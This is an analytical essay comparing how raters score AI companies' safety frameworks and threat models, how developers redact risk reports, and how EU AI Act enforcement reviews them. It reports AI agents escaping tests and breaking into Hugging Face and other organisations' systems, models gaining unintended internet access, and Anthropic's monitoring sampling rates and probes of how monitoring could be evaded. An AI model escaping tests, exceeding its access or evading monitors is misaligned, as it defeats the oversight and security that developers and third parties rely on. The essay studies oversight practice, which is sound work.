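Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI came second with 33%, followed by G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, with 24%. SaferAI discloses that it helped G42 write its framework, which gave G42 an advantage but doesn't make its score wrong.

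The team also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best provision that any of the twelve had written for each criterion. Immature science therefore can't explain all of the low scores, because other companies have already written better provisions. But the median company could triple its score by copying those provisions into its framework, even if its staff did nothing differently.

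### How a risk-modelling score is built

Meta scored highest on risk modelling with 41%, largely because it published its threat scenarios. xAI came second with 31%. Its framework lists five steps by which someone might use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon, and Stelling and colleagues consider this list the best example of a published risk model. The other ten companies scored between 4% and 29%.

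No company published probability or severity scores for its scenarios. Cohere labels the likelihood and severity of various harms from "low" to "very high", but doesn't apply the labels to scenarios. NVIDIA multiplies likelihood, severity and observability, but apparently doesn't connect the result to any scenario either. Cohere still scored up to 75% for prioritising severe and probable risks, although it came last overall.

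A low score for missing numbers partly reflects SaferAI's view that threat models should include numbers, which others dispute. Two other gaps are harder to excuse. No company scored above 10% for updating its risk models with the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack the AI model, or for having a process to look for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet. A company that does neither will tend to keep testing for the dangers it thought of first.

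An earlier SaferAI score sheet, from July 2025, shows how the criteria combine. The Future of Life Institute published the sheet, which covers five companies. The table converts the sheet's nested weights into shares of the risk-modelling score.

| Criterion | Weight | Meta's score | Meta's points | Google DeepMind's score | Google DeepMind's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses risk models for every risk area it has identified, and publishes them with dangerous details removed | 40% | 90% | 36.0 | 50% | 20.0 |
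| Defines its method precisely | 28% | 75% | 21.0 | 10% | 2.8 |
| Has a way to incorporate red-teaming findings | 6% | 10% | 0.6 | 10% | 0.6 |
| Prioritises severe and probable risks | 6% | 25% | 1.5 | 25% | 1.5 |
| Has third parties validate the risk models | 20% | 50% | 10.0 | 0% | 0 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **69.1** | | **24.9** |

Meta's score was therefore 69%, compared with 41% in the later study. Meta didn't replace its framework until April 2026, after SaferAI had finished the study, so the fall probably came from changes in SaferAI's criteria, weights or judgement. Some of the criteria have different numbers in the later study, which suggests that SaferAI reorganised them. A drop of 28 points without a new framework is hard to reconcile with Stelling and colleagues' statement that they keep their method fixed so that people can track companies over time. xAI's rise from 1% to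 31% is easier to explain, because the company replaced its draft framework with a final one in August 2025.

The weights also limit how much any of this affects a company's overall rating. In the 2025 sheet, risk modelling made up 40% of the first group, or 10% of the total, and third-party validation made up a fifth of the risk modelling score. A company that had outsiders thoroughly check all its threat models would gain only 2 points out of 100. That seems too little, given how many problems METR found in Anthropic's reasoning.

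### Risk officers and auditors

SaferAI also looks for people whose job is to challenge a company's decisions about risk. These include a senior manager who oversees risk (an executive risk officer) and internal auditors, who check whether staff follow the company's procedures. Stelling and colleagues argue that such roles help stop commercial pressure from overriding safety in other high-risk industries.

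The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft got 25% each for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors. A score of 0% means that the company hasn't publicly given auditors a part in managing these risks, though it may still have auditors.

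Governance had the largest gap between common and best practice. The median score was 20%, but a company that adopted the best provision for each governance criterion would score 75%. This gap is probably the easiest to close, because appointing an auditor doesn't require advances in AI science.

None of the twelve companies promised not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators, so all of them scored 0% on that criterion. Such interference is a real possibility, since Anthropic had a veto over two of METR's reviews, though it didn't use it.

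### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth and latest edition of its index in July 2026. The edition covers nine companies and uses evidence collected up to 3 June. Its 37 indicators fall into six domains, two of which concern threat models directly.

The first, Risk Assessment, covers what companies did with their flagship models. Three of its six indicators cover tests for dangerous capabilities (such as hacking), elicitation (testers' efforts to draw out a model's full ability), and controlled trials of uplift. The other three cover independent review of the company's evaluations, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report flaws.

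The second domain, Safety Frameworks, uses SaferAI's four groups of criteria as indicators. Its risk identification indicator measures whether a company looks for risks systematically, through literature reviews, red-teaming and varied threat modelling techniques. SaferAI shared the evidence behind its own ratings, but the institute's panel decided the grades.

The panel had seven members, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Members graded only the domains that matched their expertise and could weight the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means that everyone agreed or that half the panel gave an A and half an F.

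Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got C+ for Risk Assessment. Meta got D+, xAI got D-, and the other four companies failed. For Safety Frameworks, Anthropic led with B-, followed by OpenAI with C+, Google DeepMind with C, Meta with C- and xAI with D. Reviewers praised Meta's threat modelling but considered its treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate.

One reviewer objected that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and don't discuss how they choose which risks to assess. This objection concerns the first step of risk assessment, so better test scores wouldn't resolve it. The panel also noted that no company had run an uplift trial on the flagship model under review, and that almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its evaluations.

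A reviewer remarked that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint", which seems odd because METR's three reviews of Anthropic's risk arguments all came out before the index's cut-off date. The reviewer may have meant the tests themselves, which METR mostly didn't repeat. But METR's reviews are the closest thing the industry has to an outside check on threat models, and a rating that leaves them out gives companies less reason to commission more.

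The evidence the panel receives also affects what it can judge. For the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute prepared a sheet on each company's dangerous-capability evaluations. The sheet recorded whether the company had tested for each of four risks, what the tests covered, how the company had set them up and how it classified the model under its framework. The entry for Claude Sonnet 4.5 lists the biology tests that Anthropic used for each of two thresholds. The entry for Meta's Llama 4 notes that the company mentioned expert-designed tests for biological and chemical attacks but did not disclose their scope, method or classification. The sheet lists no biological or chemical tests for DeepSeek's R1.

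The sheet makes it easy to see which companies publish test details. It is less useful for judging whether the tests support a company's conclusion, because it has no heading for why a particular score would indicate that a model is safe.

### Why the raters disagree about Meta

SaferAI ranks Meta just above Google DeepMind, but other raters put Google DeepMind well ahead. One is AI Lab Watch (2025), a website run by Zach Stein-Perlman that scores seven companies on their efforts to prevent extreme risks. The table compares ratings from the second half of 2025 or soon after. Its letter grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

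| Company | SaferAI, frameworks | AI Safety Index, frameworks | AI Safety Index, overall | AI Lab Watch, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | C+ | 27% |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | D | 5% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D | 3% |

(Stelling and colleagues cite 20% for Google DeepMind's score on AI Lab Watch, which stood at 21% on 13 July 2025.)

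Stelling and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in what the raters assessed. They scored only the companies' frameworks, and Meta's makes more explicit commitments on risk modelling and on monitoring models after release than Google DeepMind's, which relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Other raters also count safety research and the documents that companies publish with each model.

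AI Lab Watch's weights support this. Google DeepMind scored 29% for risk assessment and Meta 1%. Since this category makes up 27% of the total, it accounts for nearly half of the gap between the two companies' overall scores. Another quarter comes from their support for safety research, where Google DeepMind scored 56% and Meta 28%. That category also accounts for most of Meta's overall score of 5%. None of the site's seven categories specifically covers safety frameworks, so Meta's published scenarios did little to raise its score.

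But scope can't explain the whole disagreement. In the 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute's panel graded frameworks as a separate domain, under the same four headings as SaferAI, and still gave Google DeepMind a C+ and Meta a D+. The institute credited Meta with the only thresholds based on outcomes, but thought Meta had set the trigger for mitigation too high and left it unclear who makes decisions. SaferAI gives credit for having a threshold, whereas the panel also judged whether the threshold was a good one.

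Small scoring changes could reverse SaferAI's ranking of the two companies. Meta leads by one point, but its overall score would fall by about 1.3 points under the 2025 sheet's weights if the reviewers had scored it one step lower on two of the risk-modelling criteria (75% instead of 90% for publishing its models, and 50% instead of 75% for defining its method). Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between neighbouring scores aren't always sharp. Their finding that both companies are far from the benchmark is much more reliable than their ranking of the two.

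Letter grades have a similar problem, because a small change in score can change the grade. OpenAI's overall grade in the index fell from C+ to C between December 2025 and July 2026, but its score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28. Over the same period, two of the panel's eight members left and one joined, and the institute added two indicators. Any of these changes could move an average by 0.03, so the lower grade is no evidence that OpenAI became less careful. xAI's fall from 1.17 to 0.65 is large enough to take more seriously.

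AI Lab Watch comes closest to judging whether companies' evaluations are good enough. Anthropic scored highest in risk assessment with only 44%, ahead of OpenAI with 32%. The site also compared test results with companies' written limits. Stelling and colleagues cite its finding that Grok 4 exceeded the cybersecurity thresholds that xAI had put in its draft framework and later deleted. When the Future of Life Institute published its latest index, the site had not been updated since September 2025, so it doesn't cover the models that now matter most.

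### From written commitments to actual practice

SaferAI sensibly excluded system cards and research papers because a framework formally commits a company to keep doing something, while a system card may describe a test that the company never repeats. Companies also differ a lot in how much they publish, so counting everything would favour the largest companies.

Because of the exclusion, a company could greatly improve its threat models without improving its score. For example, under the study's rules, SaferAI would give Anthropic no credit for the eight pathways to sabotage in its risk reports.

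A company can also score highly with a poor threat model. Meta got 90% in 2025 for using and publishing risk models, but it didn't say who the attacker was in its scenario for breaking into a corporate network. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company can satisfy their criteria even if its threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model or its auditor lacks the necessary expertise.

SaferAI also can't check whether companies keep their promises. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card and published one only later. Conversely, a company with careful staff and cautious lawyers may do more than it is willing to promise in public. The Future of Life Institute likewise says that it can't independently verify individual companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true.

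Journalists don't always distinguish between a company's documents and its practices. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) uses SaferAI's ratings as evidence that companies are "nowhere near having strong risk management practices", although SaferAI had assessed documents. SaferAI's wording encourages this reading because its description of a 100% score refers to "exemplary" implementation, which nobody can observe by reading a framework.

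The Future of Life Institute goes beyond published text by sending each company a survey, which lets the company add to the record before the panel decides its grade. In 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, although xAI had replied for the previous edition.

The survey includes questions about internal deployment, and only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to internal deployment. OpenAI indicated that outsiders had finished testing only after a period of broad internal use, so the institute recommended that it assess the risks of internal use before that use begins. That same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Following the recommendation might not have prevented the break-in, because it concerned staff using a finished model rather than the testing of an unfinished one, but it did address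 the right period, before release.

Ratings also go out of date quickly. Anthropic and Meta have replaced the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, and the institute reports updates at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as well. SaferAI updated its own ratings in July 2026. Stelling and colleagues had given Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI the joint highest score, 50%, for promising to halt development if their safeguards proved inadequate. By July 2026, the institute's reviewers had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios interpreted this as a sign that the industry's voluntary safety system was weakening before governments had a lasting replacement.

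Raters could learn more about threat models by examining a few cases as well as using their checklists. For each company, they could choose one recent release and one harm scenario, then try to follow the scenario through the tests and safeguards to the release decision. This would take longer than scoring a framework, and the result for one scenario might not hold for others. But a company couldn't improve its result just by adding a paragraph to its framework, especially if it didn't know which scenario the raters would choose.

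## What developers withhold from published threat models, and why

Readers who follow a harm scenario through to a release decision will eventually reach text the company has redacted. That text might help an attacker, help a competitor, or embarrass the company, and outsiders often can't tell which.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" in 2011 for the risk that spreading true information may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Threat models are prone to this problem because the same sentence can help both assessors and attackers. If a company writes that most attempts fail at the fourth step, assessors know to test that step, but attackers also learn that it is the one they need to solve.

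Developers also withhold text for commercial reasons. A company may hide even a harmless training method because a rival could copy it. A reviewer who has signed a confidentiality agreement can usually read a trade secret safely, but hazardous text also calls for background checks and secure computers.

### What Anthropic redacts and who sees it

Anthropic (2025) gave two grounds for redacting its pilot sabotage report, and its later reports repeat them with small changes. It removes text that would increase the risk of misuse, and text that would reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". Only the commercial ground requires Anthropic to weigh the public benefit. Read literally, the misuse ground lets it remove a passage that would help attackers only slightly, even if that passage would help critics a great deal.

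In the pilot report and the February 2026 report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic could redact text for misuse risk only if it increased that risk "directly". Anthropic left that word out of its April report on Mythos Preview. A lot of information increases risk indirectly, so the new wording could allow more redactions, though the edit may be harmless. The company's safety policy is looser still. In it, Anthropic promises to aim for as few redactions as possible but says its list of reasons for redacting is incomplete. The listed reasons include intellectual property and legal duties, such as export controls and contracts with third parties.

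For the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic gave the text it had redacted to its Stress-Testing Team and to technical employees more broadly, and promised it to some external reviewers. It said it would ask all of them whether the redactions were appropriate. This is good practice because only someone who has read both versions can say whether the public one is misleading. But the reviewers can only comment, and Anthropic decides what to redact. As GovAI points out, Anthropic also decides whether a report counts as "significantly redacted", which is one of two conditions that must both be met before it has to get an external review.

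In the Mythos Preview report, footnotes at four points in the evidence say that Anthropic redacted content "for intellectual property protection". Two of the redactions are in passages about how far Anthropic's experience with earlier models applies to the new one, and the other two are in passages about its checks on training tasks. Anthropic uses this evidence to argue that the model is unlikely to have dangerous goals, so the redactions affect a central part of its case. The footnotes are useful because they show readers where content is missing and what reason Anthropic gives.

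Readers get less help from Anthropic's company-wide report from February, which lists one appendix in its table of contents only as "[Appendix redacted]". It comes between appendices on protection levels and the security of model weights, so it probably concerns security, but readers can't tell which claims depend on it.

### The incident missing from the August report

In August 2026, Anthropic withheld an entire incident. Readers know about it because the company had an instance of Mythos 5 review the draft and published the model's criticisms. According to The Next Web, it had access to internal Slack channels, documents and code. Anthropic asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew.

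The review, which took 24 minutes, rated the incident among the most informative about the alignment of Anthropic's models and argued that the company could have published an abstract version. Anthropic called the review's three criticisms fair and said that two of them, not including the one about the redaction, would have been worth addressing in more detail given more time.

The objection seems right, because neither of Anthropic's grounds justifies leaving out a whole incident if the company can describe it without the dangerous or proprietary parts. A few sentences could cover what kind of thing the model did, how staff found out, which claim in the report the incident affects and what the company changed. Without these details, readers can't judge whether the incident supports or undermines the "low" rating for misalignment.

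The review acknowledged a conflict of interest. It is harder to dismiss as flattery, though, because it favoured more disclosure than Anthropic wanted. Readers have no official outside opinion to compare it with.

thezvi found the August report mildly reassuring, on the presumption that Anthropic wasn't silently omitting the worst. Outsiders can't test that presumption, although some of what Anthropic did publish supports it. The company disclosed that for eleven months its biological-weapons filters hadn't run on about 133 million exchanges with contractors. It also changed its February rating of the risk from "very low" to "low", because the earlier report hadn't considered the contractors' platforms at all. A company that wanted to hide everything embarrassing would have started there.

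### Stating whether the missing text matters

At the top of its Frontier Risk Report, METR states that, except where the text notes otherwise, no participating company redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. This makes the redactions less frustrating, because readers learn that someone who has seen the missing text doesn't think it changes those conclusions.

The statement depends on METR's judgement that the supporting details companies removed were not important enough to need a caveat. Those details could still matter to a reader with a different question, such as which company has the weakest monitoring. METR could also say whether the missing evidence would weaken or strengthen a company's case, since leaving out evidence that would weaken it is much more worrying.

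A reviewer can also mark which conclusions depend on unpublished evidence, so that readers know which ones they have to take on trust. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR says it read five passages that Anthropic redacted from the public version, and it tries to indicate where unpublished evidence affected its conclusions.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

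Companies can share a document with a limited audience instead of publishing it or withholding it entirely. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, published in March 2025 by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, sets out a form of tiered disclosure for tests of biological capabilities. By default, information goes to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that sharing it won't create a hazard.

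| Tier | Who receives it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Anyone | The research question, scientific field, outline of the methods, participants, models, sample tasks, method of analysis, main findings and limitations |
| 2. Trusted networks | Relevant government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors and third-party facilitators | Fully specified threat models, detailed methods, a full interpretation of the results, and how testers enhanced the model |
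| 3. Private | The developer and, where appropriate, government agencies, evaluators or companies deploying the model | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private datasets |

The Forum places "fully specified" threat models in Tier 2 and wants those for the most severe threats to stay mostly private even there. The public therefore sees a test's method and result without the scenario that explains why the test matters, and can't trace the test back to a specific threat. The Forum's wording would allow a public summary of the threat model, but its list for Tier 1 doesn't include one.

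The right tier can also depend on the result. Some experts want more openness when a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, partly so that outsiders can check the claim. If a model has crossed a threshold, researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk. This protects the public from a dangerous finding, but it gives outsiders less detail about the models that most need scrutiny.

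The Forum allows wider sharing of specific weaknesses once the developer has fixed them, or after a set period such as 12 months. Anthropic's disclosure about its contractors follows this pattern, since the company closed the gap in April and described it in August. Redactions in threat models should have a review date too, because otherwise nobody has to check whether the reason for secrecy still applies.

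The Frontier Model Forum expected to review the tiers regularly as models improved, but in September 2026 the briefs listed on its *Publications* page still included no newer edition.

### One threat model at three levels of detail

Suppose a library offers a bicycle to any child who reads ten books over the summer, and it worries that children will use an AI model to cheat. It writes three versions of its threat model, each adding to the one before.

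| Version | What the library writes | What a reader can answer | What a reader still can't answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | A child could use AI to win the prize without reading the books. Volunteers tried this, and we rate the risk as low. | What is the library worried about? Did it run a test? | Did the volunteers attempt the hard part? |
| Trusted readers | The child hands in ten book reports, then discusses them with a librarian. Fake reports nearly always pass. One cheat in ten gets through the discussion without AI, and two in ten do after practising with it. | Which defence matters most? How much does the AI add? Did the test cover the right step? | Is the discussion equally strict every day? |
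| Private | On Saturdays, the volunteer on duty asks only about the first book on the child's list. | What should the library fix first? | Are there other weaknesses that nobody has found? |

Only the private version contains information that a cheat could use immediately, and the library can publish it after retraining the Saturday volunteer. The version for trusted readers identifies the discussion as the step where cheats fail, but every child who enters already knows about the discussion. The library could therefore tell the public that its rating depends on the discussion without giving cheats much help. Parents might then point out something the staff had missed, such as an older brother who sits beside the child and whispers the answers. If the library also published the two success rates, parents would learn that AI doubles a risk the library calls "low".

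### Does the detail help attackers?

The case for withholding details from a published threat model depends on three assumptions: that the details would help attackers, that attackers can't already get them, and that trusted readers can do the job of public critics. Each assumption holds for only some passages.

Whether a detail helps attackers depends largely on how specific it is. In 2024, Anthropic announced that its security plans included fake model weights to trap intruders. A thief gains little from knowing that decoys exist, and may even be deterred, but a list of the fake files would make the decoys useless. Similarly, a developer can usually name the type of attacker and the general course of an attack without helping anyone carry it out, but naming an unpatched weakness might help.

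In a sabotage threat model, the attacker is an AI model, which could learn about the defences from its training data. thezvi's summary of the August report includes the share of internal activity that Anthropic monitors, such as one monitor's 25% sample of potentially impactful actions in the most common coding tools. Anthropic concedes that a sufficiently aware AI could predict some of what its monitoring misses, so it had some reason to withhold these figures, but it published them anyway. Publishing sampling rates seems right, because outsiders need them to judge the monitoring and a random sample still catches some of an AI's actions even if the AI knows the rate.

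### Could attackers find it elsewhere?

Anthropic came close to testing whether attackers could guess what it withholds about its monitoring. It asked Mythos 5, Model 2 and earlier models to guess the system's most important weaknesses, and none mentioned the ones that most concerned the company, which include simple ways to turn the monitoring off. If the models were trying, that is a good reason to keep the specifics private. A company could run a similar test on a biological threat model by asking specialists who haven't read it to name the hardest step. If most of them answer correctly, redacting that step won't keep it from a well-qualified attacker.

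Comparing companies' reports can also expose needless secrecy. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that each included some useful details that the others didn't. If one company can safely publish a type of detail, another company that omits it probably does so for a reason other than safety, such as habit, commercial secrecy or a lack of time. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the same detail could be more sensitive for a model that did better on the test.

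The Frontier Model Forum would reply that drawing attention to overlooked public information can be dangerous, which it calls an attention hazard. A fact might sit unnoticed in an obscure journal until a leading AI company describes it as the main obstacle to an attack. The Forum therefore publishes its own material on the subject only after specialists have reviewed it, according to its *AI-Bio Workstream* page. This argument works for specific technical steps but is much weaker for general claims. Anthropic evidently agrees, because its published definition of CB-2 names scarce human expertise as the primary barrier to developing novel weapons.

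### Can trusted readers replace public critics?

Trusted readers are better at checking evidence, and preparing documents for them can be useful in itself. Anthropic (2026) had searched its records for cases in which models gained unintended internet access during tests. In August, while assembling transcripts that METR had requested but not yet reviewed, Anthropic noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident in it. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

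But a company chooses its trusted readers and may leave out the person who knows about a particular problem. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models they weren't supposed to have. Public critics are also well placed to question assumptions. thezvi could dispute whether scarce expertise is the right focus for CB-2 only because Anthropic had published that part of its threat model.

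Outside critics sometimes withhold their reasoning too. thezvi suspects that Anthropic is wrong about one of its reasons for considering deliberate tampering with its models a low risk, but he prefers not to explain why in public. Companies therefore need to give critics a private way to send such objections, and to reply publicly with at least whether the objection changed anything.

An invented example shows how the three premises combine. Suppose a passage would raise attackers' chance of success by 10% if it were new to them, but there is an 80% chance they already know it. Publishing it then raises the expected risk by 0.2 × 10% = 2%. If public readers have a 10% chance of spotting a flaw whose repair would cut the risk by 30%, publishing also lowers the expected risk by 0.1 × 30% = 3%. The reduction is larger than the increase, so the company should publish.

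If trusted reviewers would have found half of those flaws anyway, public criticism is worth only 1.5%, and the company should keep the passage private. Nobody knows these numbers precisely, and small changes within the plausible range can reverse the answer, so a company should decide passage by passage and record its reasons.

### The security of reviewers' access

Every additional reader could leak the material or have it stolen. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, examined a similar problem in model testing in a 2026 study, which the Croatian technology site Bug.hr covered in *Sigurnosno testiranje umjetne inteligencije postaje noćna mora*. Useful testing requires companies to let outsiders use advanced models, and each new form of access creates an opportunity for theft, manipulation, espionage or misuse. RUSI offers a matrix of access types and threat scenarios.

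Some of the biggest risks RUSI identifies are ordinary ones, such as stolen or badly handled credentials, accounts that nobody closes properly, and users with more privileges than they need. RUSI rejects the industry's tendency to treat frontier AI security as a completely new problem that needs new solutions. It also found that laboratories, evaluators and governments define secure access differently. One evaluator may get limited use of a model through an API, while another sees its internal workings or training environment. RUSI warns that hostile states and criminals could exploit the gaps between organisations and jurisdictions, and calls for formal international rules.

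Anthropic's trouble with contractors shows that these risks are real. The contractors behind the April discovery had obtained an API key that, for about two weeks, gave access to Mythos Preview without its biological filters. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and that nobody took model weights or customer data. The August report also acknowledges that, before April, an attacker could probably have got a job with one of Anthropic's vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough to get around the filters. People who test a safeguard often need to switch it off, so a company has to vet them at least as carefully as it vets ordinary users.

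Reviewing a threat model requires much less access than testing a model. METR based its reviews of Anthropic's reports largely on documents, answers to questions and samples of data, none of which would let a thief run an unfiltered model. But a company can't take back a copied page the way it can cancel a stolen password, so reviewers could read the few most hazardous pages at the company's office and leave without a copy.

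Adding a few outside readers also raises the risk of a leak only slightly if many employees can already read the full text. Suppose each reader has an independent 0.5% chance per year of leaking a document or having it stolen. The chance of at least one leak is about 5% with 10 readers and about 63% with the 200 employees who can reportedly read Anthropic's full risk reports. Three external reviewers would add less than one percentage point to that 63%. The risk of a leak is therefore a weak reason to refuse them access, unless their security is far worse than Anthropic's.

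## What the law requires and what governments review

Companies mostly decide which outsiders see an unredacted threat model. The main exception is in the European Union, where developers that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI promise to show a regulator their full risk assessments. American state laws require much less, and government testers in Britain and the United States depend on companies' cooperation.

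To compare these regimes, suppose a company assesses whether its new model could help with cyberattacks on hospitals. Its only harm scenario involves an expert, state-backed team, and the company concludes that the model adds little because such a team could already do nearly everything itself. The company never considers a gang of amateurs, who might gain far more. Its tests may be excellent and its conclusion about the experts correct, but the assessment misses the main danger.

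### What signatories of the EU Code must write

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale harms specific to such models. Independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practice to show providers one way of complying. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta isn't on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

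In the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) name four risks that every provider of such a model must consider:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

Signatories must also search for other systemic risks. Because the list is fixed, a company can't drop a risk for being hard to measure. OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework in 2025, but as a signatory it still has to assess manipulation. Cohere has also signed, so if one of its models counted as posing systemic risk, the company couldn't leave out loss of control on the grounds that the threat models were unclear.

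A single-sentence rule requires signatories to develop "appropriate" harm scenarios for each risk. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. Signatories have to judge how many scenarios to write and in how much detail. The rule doesn't require scenarios to specify an actor, the steps of an attack or the uplift from the model.

Signatories then build on the scenarios through threat modelling, which Samwald and colleagues call "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. The methods must be at least "state of the art". The glossary defines this as the forefront of research and practice but doesn't name any method. Finally, signatories estimate the probability and severity of the harm, either in numbers or in words such as "moderate", which is one of the Code's examples.

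The rules for the steps that follow a scenario are more demanding. Testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the attackers in the scenario could. Thresholds must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level. The company must explain why its thresholds keep the risk acceptable, add a safety margin, and proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable.

In the hospital case, these rules would push the company to test its model as thoroughly as a state-backed team would, but they wouldn't require it to consider what amateurs could do with the model. However, the Code's description of cyber risk includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", so an official could cite that phrase to argue that a set of scenarios involving only experts isn't appropriate.

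### The report to the AI Office

Before a signatory puts a model on the EU market, it writes a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies. The report includes:

- the reasons for accepting the risk, and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
- how the company decided to proceed, and whether outsiders influenced the decision
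- the results of the risk modelling, with assumptions about how people will use the model
- an estimate of each risk, and a comparison of the risk with and without safeguards
- all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- any available reports from outside evaluators

This covers most of the chain from scenario to decision. The random samples are especially useful, since an official who reads them can see whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because the test software crashed. The main weakness is that the company only has to describe the "results" of its risk modelling, so it could report a conclusion and leave out the scenarios it considered and rejected. The AI Office can ask for more, since signatories must keep track of their key decisions and why they chose a particular method.

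The AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. In Anthropic's public reports, by contrast, the company decides what to withhold from readers. But the office doesn't have to approve anything, and the report is due only by the time the model goes on sale. If the office believes a company is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days later. In the meantime, the company submits an interim version with its reasons for proceeding and any material changes to the wider risk landscape. The interim version doesn't have to include the risk modelling, so a model could be in use for three weeks before the office sees its threat model.

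Companies must update the report if something materially undermines their reasons for accepting the risk, such as a serious incident or a near miss. They must also update it at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions.

Signatories need independent outside evaluators as well as their own testers, with two exceptions. The first is for a company that looked early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't find anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The second is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and the company must not reasonably foresee any materially different harm scenario for it. This last condition has a perverse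 effect, because a company that overlooks a scenario is more likely to qualify for the exception.

The outside evaluators test the model, but the Code doesn't ask them to judge whether the company chose the right scenarios. METR made that judgment when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage reports.

The public sees much less than the AI Office. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. A summary of a Model Report must describe the results and safeguards at a high level, but it doesn't have to include any scenarios. Anthropic already publishes more than this in its risk reports.

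### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can request documents, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A company with inadequate safeguards risks a fine of €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

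So far the office has mainly requested information, and it sent its first formal requests in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and another, sent to more than 30 companies, about training data. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate a model itself. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

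On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped from tests and entered other organisations' systems. Signatories have to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. According to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, Virkkunen said that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked complete information and had sometimes learned of incidents from the press. She suspected that the companies themselves didn't always know what their agents were doing.

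In one of its November questions, the Commission asked the companies how they had changed their risk assessment and safety practices after the incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). A good answer would have to explain which scenario was missing from the company's threat model. The Commission did not directly ask in any of the published questions whether the original scenarios were adequate, though it may have done so in the full letters.

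It is also unclear how far the Act covers testing. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so some lawyers think it doesn't apply to these incidents, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

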